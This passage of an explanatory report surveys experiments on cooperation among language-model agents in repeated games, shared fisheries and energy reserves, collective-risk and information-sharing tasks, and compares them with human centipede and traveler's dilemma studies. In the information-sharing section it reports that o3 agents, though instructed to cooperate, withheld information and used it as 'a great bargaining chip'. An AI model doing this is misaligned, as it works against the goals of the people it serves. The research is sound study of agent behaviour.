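Affonso cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once and gave 37.7% of their tokens in public goods games. These rates are near the middle of the models' range. But the models played the same opponent ten times, which gives more reason to cooperate than a single round does. The last round of a game with a known end is a closer comparison, because nobody can retaliate afterward. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated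 in 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth.

Defecting from the start, as GPT-5 Nano did, scores poorly against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 that Affonso used in one version of the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection over ten rounds earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32. Two perfectly rational players would still defect throughout, by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. Each would defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

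### How much of the past a model sees

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play the same opponents for up to 500 rounds. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, and the prompt told the models this and asked them to aim for long-term reward. The models could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, depending on the condition, and had to write out their reasoning before each decision. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the public goods game.

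| Model | 0 rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

A little memory helps because a model that can't see what the others did can't reward or punish them for it. Beyond a few rounds, extra memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in essentially every round whenever they could see at least one past round, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80.

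The two GPT-OSS models, the only reasoning models of the seven, cooperated least in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible. The larger one did no better than the smaller one, although it is much more capable.

In a trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of both sides cooperating, and cooperation recovered substantially. Cooperation had therefore fallen because of what the history contained, not its length. This doesn't prove that the models were reasoning badly, since a player who reciprocates would also cooperate more after seeing a friendlier record. Better evidence that the models lost potential gains is that pairs with short memories earned more under the same payoffs. Gemma-3-12B's average reward in the trust game fell from 8.59 with two visible rounds to 5.19 with 80.

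Removing the written reasoning generally slowed the decline in cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it, because writing gave the model space to list past defections and justify retaliating. The typical effect must be smaller, because Liu and colleagues picked the game in which reasoning did each model the most harm, and Llama cooperated fully in the other three games while writing out its reasoning.

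They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not trained on. Its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding barely changed, so cooperation can change a lot with little change in general capability. The training could have taught the model simply to cooperate rather than to reason about long-term benefits, since 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice.

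Results vary widely between studies, even for one model. Llama-3.3-70B gave 94% of its tokens in the game with sanctions and cooperated in every round of the long prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated 20% of the time in Affonso's games. There, it cooperated slightly more often after an opponent defected than after one cooperated, which fits no sensible strategy.

### Devices that make cooperation pay

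Tewolde and colleagues found that all but one of their models defected when a game was played once, so they changed the rules to give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the partner gets nothing.

In the repeated game, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and each model received the history of the last three rounds. Under the reputation rules, partners changed every round, but each model received a record of how its new partner had treated others. A fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners.

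A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows. If it cooperates when both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone, delegating never leaves a player worse off. A contract changes the payoffs. For example, if any player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

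The table shows average earnings across all four games, scaled so that 0% is what players earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Device | All six | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 9% | 13% | 11% | 14% | 9% | −13% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 15% | 9% | 27% | 28% | 32% | 26% |
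| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 28% | 20% | 38% | 33% | 40% | 34% |
| Repetition | 59% | 63% | 65% | 62% | 59% | 54% | 50% |
| Mediator | 70% | 87% | 85% | 86% | 76% | 58% | 24% |
| Contract | 80% | 106% | 114% | 56% | 83% | 78% | 45% |

The stronger models generally made better use of mediators. GPT-4o sometimes recognized the best action but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Scores under contracts partly reflect gains made at other players' expense, so Gemini could exceed 100%. Claude seems to have scored low because it was too generous toward models that defected.

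The ranking reversed under reputation, where Qwen3-30B, one of the weakest models, earned the most. More information about the partner's past also made outcomes worse on average, as it did in the long repeated games. Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's results under repetition or mediation.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. With no device to encourage cooperation, average earnings fell to 2% of the possible gain. With repetition, mediators or contracts, they rose to between 99% and 100%. The calculation uses the existing results for each pairing, so it doesn't allow for models that learn new ways to exploit a device.

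### Why good prediction can still end in defection

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with mediators or contracts, any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game can itself be an equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and the fuller reputation system if further rounds are likely enough. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

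Better prediction of a partner's behavior doesn't settle whether agents reach efficient agreements. Some agents predict a partner's strategy from its past moves and then play whatever earns the most against that prediction. Game theorists have shown that, under fairly general conditions, such agents come to predict each other accurately, provided neither started by ruling out what the other actually does. Their play is then a Nash equilibrium by definition, because each is responding as well as it can to the other's actual strategy.

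Defection may still be a bad choice. In the prisoner's dilemma from Tewolde and colleagues, with a continuation probability of 0.8, suppose each agent thinks its partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. By the same calculation as for the Warwick game, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is above one in four.

If both agents put that chance at 30%, both cooperate, see the other cooperate, and continue to the end. If both put it at 20%, both defect in the first round, conclude from the other's defection that their pessimism was justified, and never cooperate. Both pairs predict accurately and respond optimally, but the second pair earns half as much because its first guesses were lower. More computing power wouldn't help that pair unless it improved those guesses.

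### Why the human pattern doesn't carry over neatly

In Proto and colleagues' study of people, high and low scorers on intelligence tests cooperated at similar rates at first and diverged later. Language models already differed in the first round of Affonso's cooperation games, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated every time. Training apparently gives each model its own initial tendency to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner, and this tendency doesn't follow capability.

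Low-scoring people lapsed partly because they lost track of the game, but many language models cooperate less because they have an exact record of 80 rounds in view. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which very long memories reduced human cooperation too.

When both sides can punish defection, the evidence from models is closer to the human pattern. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models in *CoopEval*, earned the least under repetition, although the gaps were small compared with the uncertainty. Models and people differ more in games played only once. Higher-scoring truck drivers were more likely to send their $5 to a stranger, while newer language models almost never cooperated in a one-off trust game. However, the models were told to maximize their own points, while the drivers were free to care about the person who received the money.

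## Language models sharing a resource or a task

In the dilemmas described so far, the payoffs stay the same from round to round whatever the players do. But in a fishery or a water supply, what people take now changes how much they can take later.

### How a renewable resource runs out

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch as much as they like, and the fish left behind double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish die out. The largest sustainable harvest is half the stock, because the remaining half doubles and restores it. From a full lake, each fisher can therefore take 10 tons a month forever. If each tries to take 12, the lake lasts three months:

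| Month | Stock at start | Caught | Left | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The group ends up with 160 tons, compared with 600 tons a year at 10 tons each.

One fisher can still gain by taking too much. If a single fisher takes 20 tons in the first month, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group has to catch 30 tons the next month instead of 50, which is 4 tons less for each fisher. The greedy fisher gains 10 tons and then loses 4, while the other four lose 4 each. The group loses 10 tons, because each extra ton caught would have become two.

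### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim from this lake and two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Five copies of one model chose their harvests privately each month, saw what the others had taken, and then talked. The table covers 13 of the models, all now outdated, and shows how many of each model's 15 runs lasted the full twelve months.

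| Company | Runs that lasted, weaker to stronger models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 0%, GPT-4 7%, GPT-4-turbo 40%, GPT-4o 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 0%, Sonnet 0%, Opus 47% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-72B 0%, Qwen-110B 20% |
| Meta | Llama-3-8B 0%, Llama-3-70B 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B 0%, Mixtral-8x7B 0% |

Most of the groups that failed every time caught only about 17% of the sustainable yearly total, which is what a group gets by taking all 100 tons in the first month. GPT-4o's groups averaged 55%.

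Stronger models did better within three of the five families, and in the other two no model succeeded. This is the clearest evidence from shared-resource experiments that capability helps. But the top three models, which succeeded in 8, 7 and 6 runs, are too close to rank.

Piatti and colleagues think the weaker models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their harvests. Groups lasted significantly longer when the prompt warned what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. But the warning stated that amount as well as suggesting a moral principle, so the models didn't have to calculate it. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When the experimenters added a newcomer that sought only its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted fell from 53% to 33%.

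### Newer models in the fishery

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments and added models such as DeepSeek-V3. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the warning, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, stronger models led weaker ones to behave more like them. Low scorers at Warwick similarly cooperated more among high scorers.

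In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery. Each of the five agents needed 7 tons a month and starved once its savings ran out. With a lake that could sustain 50 tons a month, more than the 35 they needed, the groups got through twelve months without starvation in only 52.5% of 40 runs. When the agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, this rose to 75%, although the increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

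In the hardest version, the lake shrank until it could sustain only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents. Without laws no group avoided starvation, and with laws one group in 40 did. The agents often proposed removing a member but almost always voted the proposal down. Letting the models reason at length raised the number of successes to 11, all of which involved removing members. A starting fund of 100 units also led to 11 successes, but in ten of them all five agents stayed, because the group could support those who fell short.

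### A shared energy reserve

Real resources rarely double every month. In many models of fish stocks, growth is slow when the stock is small or near its limit and fastest in between. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to an electricity reserve shared by four agents. Each round, a stock *S* in a reserve of capacity *K* regrows by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *r* sets the speed. With a capacity of 60 kWh and *r* at 0.611, a reserve with 10 kWh regains about 5.1 kWh, and an empty one regains nothing. Regrowth peaks at about 9.2 kWh when the reserve is half full, so that is the most the agents can together harvest each round without depleting it.

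The agents needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve, and the experimenters varied how fast it regrew. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running, did not tell it to cooperate, and did not let the agents communicate. The table shows how far the reserve fell on average below half full, the level at which it regrows fastest.

| Model | Need is 80% of peak regrowth | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
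| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

In the scarcest condition, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth, ranging from 1.04 for GPT-5.4-mini to 1.48 for Gemini. The reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

The collapse was avoidable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner would do if it chose one policy for all four agents, and the planner kept the reserve healthy in every condition. So did four selfish optimizers, as long as they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse. The models acted as if they were impatient, though the researchers note that poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could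 produce the same behavior.

The cost of impatience can be roughly calculated from the experiment's prices, which are 0.5 for each kWh an agent does without and 1 for each kWh bought from the grid. A group that kept the reserve half full would have to do without about 1.8 kWh a round, at a cost of 0.9. Once the reserve is empty, the group must do without or buy all 11 kWh, at a cost of 5.5 to 11 a round. The runs lasted only 24 rounds and most reserves emptied in the second half, so much of this cost would have come after the experiment ended.

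More reasoning didn't reliably help. At high reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest condition dropped from 46% to 10%, but Grok's stayed at 58% and GPT's rose from 39% to 46%. GPT's increase could be due to chance.

### Hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents by having each model write its strategy once, as a program. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that were either selfish or collective (putting the group first). The programs then played a public goods game, a shared-resource game, and a collective-risk game in which the group avoids a disaster if at least half contribute.

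Welfare generally fell as the share of selfish programs grew, though at different points for different models. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective programs dropped to about 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish, because its selfish programs often cooperated until the last round. But in the shared-resource game, a group of 64 collective Gemini programs reached only 50% of the possible welfare. Welfare in the collective-risk game was highest when about half the programs were collective, because contributions beyond the threshold are wasted.

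Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the model and attitude of others who earn more. The table shows the resulting total welfare, from 0% for the worst possible to 100% for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfishness is more advantageous in larger groups in these games. In this public goods game, where contributions are doubled, a player gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of 4 but only about 3% of it in a group of 64. Selfish strategies therefore spread, and even a very capable agent would have less reason to contribute.

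### Contributing whatever the risk

Waste can also come from cooperating too much, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) shows. Six players each started with 40 units and had ten rounds to build a shared pool of 120, contributing 0, 2 or 4 units a round. If the pool fell short, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's remaining units with a probability the players knew.

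If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes and the probability of catastrophe is *p*, each can expect 40(1 − *p*), so reaching the target is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. If *p* is zero, contributing only lowers a player's payoff.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of best payoff lost |
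|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

The last two columns cover all 11 risk levels, from zero to certainty. All the models except Grok contributed about the same amount at every positive risk level. Grok's groups always reached the target and then kept contributing. Qwen's agents mostly contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which leaves the pool at 108, short of the target, and wastes their contributions.

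When Huynh and colleagues separately asked Claude, Gemini and GPT which strategy had the higher average payoff, the models usually answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions barely changed. A player who greatly fears losing everything might still contribute at low risk, but this can't explain contributing at zero risk.

The even split also left no margin if one agent contributed too little. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed enough extra to reach the target despite the same replacement, so contributing slightly more than an even share can protect a group against an unreliable partner.

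### Helping when it costs nothing

All these games give agents some reason not to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* Ten copies of one model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task required four pieces of information that different agents held. An agent could send a piece for free and keep its own copy. A public directory listed who held what, and every agent's prompt included instructions to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

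The best policy is to ask for everything needed, send whatever others ask for, and submit each finished task. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, any remaining shortfall should come mostly from agents not sending what was requested. When software answered every request, any shortfall should come from agents failing to ask or submit properly. The table gives each result as a share of 204 tasks.

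| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 could do its part of the work but didn't share. In its private notes, 39% of entries mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". The same model took the largest share of the surplus in the price negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues, so it may have carried a haggling habit into a setting with nothing to haggle over.

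Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is weaker. The model answered 95% of requests when it made them itself, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding. When software made the requests, its output fell from 50% to 17%, and the messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23. The number of requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case the test doesn't clearly separate unwillingness from incompetence.

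Three remedies each raised output for some models. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output, to 77% of the maximum, and raised DeepSeek-R1's to 82%. Paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to 49%. Hiding other agents' revenue, public system messages and each agent's own past notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's low output but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

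### How much depends on capability

Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between a model's output and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answers better. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so capability could help a great deal or do harm. Among models from the same company, o3 did worse than o3-mini, but Gemini-2.5-Pro did much better than Gemini-2.5-Flash.

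The energy, collective-risk and hundreds-of-agents studies can't settle whether more intelligent agents reach more efficient agreements, because each used only one model per company. A difference between Grok and Gemini could come from their training as easily as from their ability. The energy study's test of reasoning effort avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself, but it covers only three models, one of which improved.

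Changing the prompt often matters more than changing the model. In Huynh and colleagues' game, telling agents that only their own payoff mattered cut zero-risk contributions from 20.9 units to 0.3 for Claude and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini, but hardly changed Grok's. In a test by Rehm, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise the share of agents voting to remove themselves from 2.5% to 91%.

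Larger groups can waste more, but they don't always. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group from 10 agents to 20, Gemini-2.5-Pro's share of the maximum fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 65% to 51%, while o3's stayed near 18%. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy higher earners and found that a larger population could favour cooperation if the groups within it stayed small. With six agents, all in one group, copying favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least earns more than the rest of the group. With 30 agents in randomly drawn groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because Gemini's agents often met each other and reached the target.

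## Games in which sharper reasoning lowers everyone's payoff

A group that planned further ahead could have kept the lake stocked and the energy reserve half full. In some other games, looking further ahead leaves both players with less, because each sees that the other will stop cooperating at the end and so stops earlier. Economists have closely studied two such games, the centipede game and the traveler's dilemma, in some experiments with people who should reason unusually well, such as chess players and game theorists.

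### The centipede game

Two players, White and Black, take turns to stop the game or pass. The total they share doubles with every pass, but a player who passes gets less if the other stops on the next move. These are the payoffs that Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used:

| Where the game stops | White gets | Black gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (White) | $4 | $1 | $5 |
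| Move 2 (Black) | $2 | $8 | $10 |
| Move 3 (White) | $16 | $4 | $20 |
| Move 4 (Black) | $8 | $32 | $40 |
| Move 5 (White) | $64 | $16 | $80 |
| Move 6 (Black) | $32 | $128 | $160 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 | $320 |

Backward induction starts from the last move. At move 6, Black gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so a player who cares only about money stops. Foreseeing this, White does better to stop at move 5 for $64 than to pass and get $32. By the same reasoning, Black stops at move 4, White at move 3, and so on back to move 1, where White takes $4 and leaves Black $1. Two selfish players who both reason this way end up with a combined $5 of a possible $320, or 1.6%. Both would have earned more if the game had lasted until move 3 or later.

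### When passing pays

That argument requires White to be nearly certain that Black will stop at the next move. Suppose White thinks Black will pass with probability *q*. If White passes and Black stops, White gets $2 instead of $4. If Black passes too, White can stop at move 3 and get $16. Passing is therefore better if 2(1 − *q*) + 16*q* is more than 4, that is, if *q* is above 1/7, or about 14%. The same figure applies at every move except the last, because the payoffs keep growing in the same proportions.

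In Levitt, List and Sadoff's experiment, about 90% of opponents passed at move 2, and 37% of those who reached move 6 passed there even though it cost them $64. First movers who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average. The average pair earned about $76, which is 24% of the maximum and 15 times what backward induction would have given them.

Levitt and colleagues also describe a gap in the theory that Philip Reny pointed out. Each player may start out believing that the other is rational. But if White passes at move 1, which the theory says a rational player never does, Black can't keep that belief about White. White then can't be sure that Black will play as the theory predicts.

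A selfish player may also pass to look like someone who always passes. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move in McKelvey and Palfrey's original experiment. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by supposing that about 5% of people pass at every move. These people are too few to justify passing on their own, but a selfish Black can imitate them for a few moves so that White keeps passing, then stop near the end. Affonso suggests that Gemini 3 Pro did something similar when it cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

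White can justify passing without guessing what Black will do. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) considers players who want to limit their regret, which is the difference between what they earn and the most they could have earned against the other player's strategy. If White stops at once and Black would always have passed, White's regret is $252. If White never stops, White's regret is at most $32, which happens if Black stops at move 6 and White could have stopped at move 5.

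### Two studies of chess players

Chess players regularly work out positions from the end backwards, so they should be more likely than most people to find the backward-induction solution to the centipede game. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play this game against each other. Of those who moved first, 69% stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. Stopping immediately is what the theory predicts, and it left each pair with less than 2% of the largest total they could have earned.

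Levitt and colleagues then repeated the experiment at two American tournaments with 206 chess players. Only four of the 102 first movers (3.9%) stopped immediately. None of the 16 grandmasters did, whereas all 26 grandmasters in the earlier study had, a difference that chance can't explain.

Levitt and colleagues followed the earlier design closely, but Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they faced another chess player, while Levitt's probably only assumed it because they were at a tournament. Levitt's players also played other games with the same partner, but they did not know this in advance, and those who played the centipede game first stopped immediately just as rarely (1.9%).

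Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players saw the game as a chance to cooperate. Tournament chess players often agree to a draw before a game when it suits both, and some agree to share the prize money. One grandmaster, who reached the end of the game, explained why he had passed by saying of his anonymous opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." But the players in the earlier study presumably knew similar customs, and most of them stopped.

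Both results could come from players who reasoned well but had different expectations about their opponents. A selfish White should stop at once only if at least six in seven opponents would stop at the next move. Grandmasters who expected to face others like themselves were right to stop, and Levitt's players were right to pass. This doesn't explain why the two groups of chess players had such different expectations.

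### The race to 100

Levitt and colleagues tested whether passing came from poor reasoning by having the same people play a game that tests only backward induction. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. If the players add numbers from 1 to 10 instead, the first player can always win by starting with 1 and then reaching 12, 23 and so on up to 89.

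The loser gets nothing, so the players cannot gain by cooperating, and the winning strategy works whatever the opponent does. In 57% of pairs playing the 1-to-9 version, one player took control at 10 and made no later mistake. In only 13% of pairs playing the 1-to-10 version, one player took control on the first move and made no later mistake, although the reasoning is the same. Even experts at backward induction had trouble applying it when the pattern was less obvious.

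The table compares performance in the race with choices in the centipede game. The counts come from the stopping rates that Levitt and colleagues report for each move.

| Performance in the two races | Players | Stopped at move 1 of the centipede game | Stopped at any move, share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 15 | 0 of 10 | 16% |
| Some mistakes, but solved one race at the first chance or both before the end | 66 | 0 of 17 | 28% |
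| Solved one race before the end, but not at the first chance | 36 | 2 of 20 | 32% |
| Solved neither before the end | 87 | 2 of 55 | 15% |

The best and worst players in the race passed about equally often in the centipede game. Only ten of the perfect solvers moved first, so the share of such players who would stop at once could be as high as about a quarter, but it is very unlikely to be near 69%. Two perfect solvers reached move 6 and both passed, giving up $64 each. A player can see that loss without backward induction, so these two must have cared about something besides their own money.

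### How many steps ahead people think

Iriberri and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by designing 16 centipede games. In some, the total payoff grew with each pass, as in the usual version, and in others it stayed the same, shrank, or rose and fell. A generous player and a careless one would behave the same in the usual game but differently in some of the others.

In most of the games, only about 10% of people stopped at the first move. Two models explained most of the other choices. In one, players make random mistakes, but make costly ones less often, and expect others to do the same. In the other, called level-k thinking, players reason a limited number of steps ahead, as in Crawford's analysis of traders. Generosity and fairness explained very little. Iriberri and colleagues note that Healy's study found a role for social preferences, but it used only games in which the total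 payoff always grew, which may exaggerate the effect of generosity.

Level-k thinking shows how extra reasoning can reduce what a pair earns. A player at level 0 picks a plan at random: stop at the first, second or third chance, or never. A player at level 1 chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a player at level 2 the best reply to level 1, and so on. With the payoffs above, two players at the same level would do the following:

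| Level of both players | Game stops at | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move 6 | $160 |
| 2 | Move 5 | $80 |
| 3 | Move 4 | $40 |
| 4 | Move 3 | $20 |
| 5 | Move 2 | $10 |
| 6 | Move 1 | $5 |

Each extra step of reasoning halves the players' total payoff, and it doesn't always help the player who takes it. A level-6 White who meets a level-1 Black stops at once and gets $4, but could have had $64 by waiting until move 5. Thinking more steps ahead helps a player only if it improves their forecast of what the other player will do. Iriberri and colleagues included only levels 1 to 3 in their analysis because earlier experiments had found that these were the most common.

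### The traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised the traveler's dilemma in 1994 and describes it in *The Traveler's Dilemma* in Scientific American. An airline has damaged two passengers' identical antiques, and each passenger must claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the claims match, the airline pays both passengers that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant gets the lower amount plus a $2 bonus, and the higher claimant gets the lower amount minus a $2 penalty. If the claims are $46 and $100, the passengers get $48 and $44.

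If both claim $100, each gets $100. But either could get $101 by claiming $99. If both see this and claim $99, either could do better with $98, and so on down to $2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2, which gives the pair $4 of a possible $200.

If the only allowed claims were $2 and $3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because claiming $2 would pay more whatever the other passenger did. With the full range, the best claim depends on the other passenger's. Against a claim of $95, the best reply is $94, which pays $96. Claiming $100 pays $93, and the equilibrium claim of $2 pays $4. A passenger therefore loses little by overestimating the other's claim but can lose almost everything by underestimating it.

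In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (2005), Becker, Carter and Naeve asked members of the Game Theory Society to play the game. Each of the 51 entrants submitted a strategy to use against all the others, and one randomly chosen entrant won $20 times their average payoff. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, three chose $2, ten chose $100 and 23 chose between $95 and $99. The winner's average payoff was $85, which earned them $1,700.

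These players knew the equilibrium argument, but very few of them played $2 or expected others to. Given those expectations, claims in the high 90s were sensible. The ten who claimed $100 are harder to explain as money-maximizers, because $99 never pays less than $100 and sometimes pays more. Basu suggests that many people would rather not let down the other traveler for the sake of a dollar.

Even players who follow the argument to the end would do better if one of them could commit in advance. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that the outcome improves greatly if one player can commit to a claim first. If the first passenger commits to $100, the second does best by claiming $99 and gets $101, while the first gets $97. Together they get $198, instead of $4 without commitment. In the centipede game, if Black could make a binding promise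 never to stop, White would pass every time and Black would get $64 instead of $1.

### How the bonus changes claims

The equilibrium claim is the lowest one allowed, whatever the size of the bonus, but people's actual claims depend heavily on it. Capra and colleagues at the University of Virginia had economics students make claims between 80 and 200 cents, and varied the bonus and penalty between groups. The average claim was 180 with a 5-cent bonus and 120 with an 80-cent bonus. Over repeated play, claims fell towards 80 when the bonus was large and rose towards 200 when it was small.

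Experience therefore moved some groups closer to the efficient outcome and others further away, because the temptation to undercut depended on the size of the bonus. Undercutting a matching claim by one cent gains 4 cents when the bonus is 5 cents and 79 cents when it is 80 cents.

*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) offers a rule that predicts the change. It judges a pair of claims by the least each player could get if the other switched to a more profitable claim. If both players claim $100 in the $2-to-$100 game with a $2 bonus, either can gain only by switching to $99, which leaves the other with $97. With a $50 bonus, switching to any claim from $51 to $99 is profitable and could leave the other player with as little as $1, so claiming $2 is safer.

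Becchetti, Basu and Stanca (2011), in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, varied each player's bonus and penalty separately. A player's own stakes explained the whole effect on that player's claims. Raising the other player's stakes lowered claims only when the player's own stakes were low. They found that risk aversion explained much of how choices changed, so a cautious player might claim less than an equally able but bolder one.

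Ariel Rubinstein timed about 2,500 people online as they chose a number from 180 to 300, with a bonus of 5 for the lower number and no real money at stake. More than half chose 300, and fewer than one in seven chose the equilibrium of 180. People who chose 295 to 299 took 96 seconds on average, and those who chose 300 or anything from 181 to 294 took about 70. People who thought longer therefore undercut slightly, which lowers a pair's combined payoff very little. But thinking time is only a rough sign of reasoning, and nobody lost anything by answering carelessly.

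### What players believe about each other

In a laboratory experiment, Palacios-Huerta and Volij had students and chess players play the centipede game ten times. Students who faced other students rarely stopped at the first move. When students faced chess players, games ended there ten times as often. The students were presumably no better at reasoning, but they had more reason to expect their opponents to stop. Some of the increase may have come from chess players stopping when they moved first, and some from students learning over the ten games.

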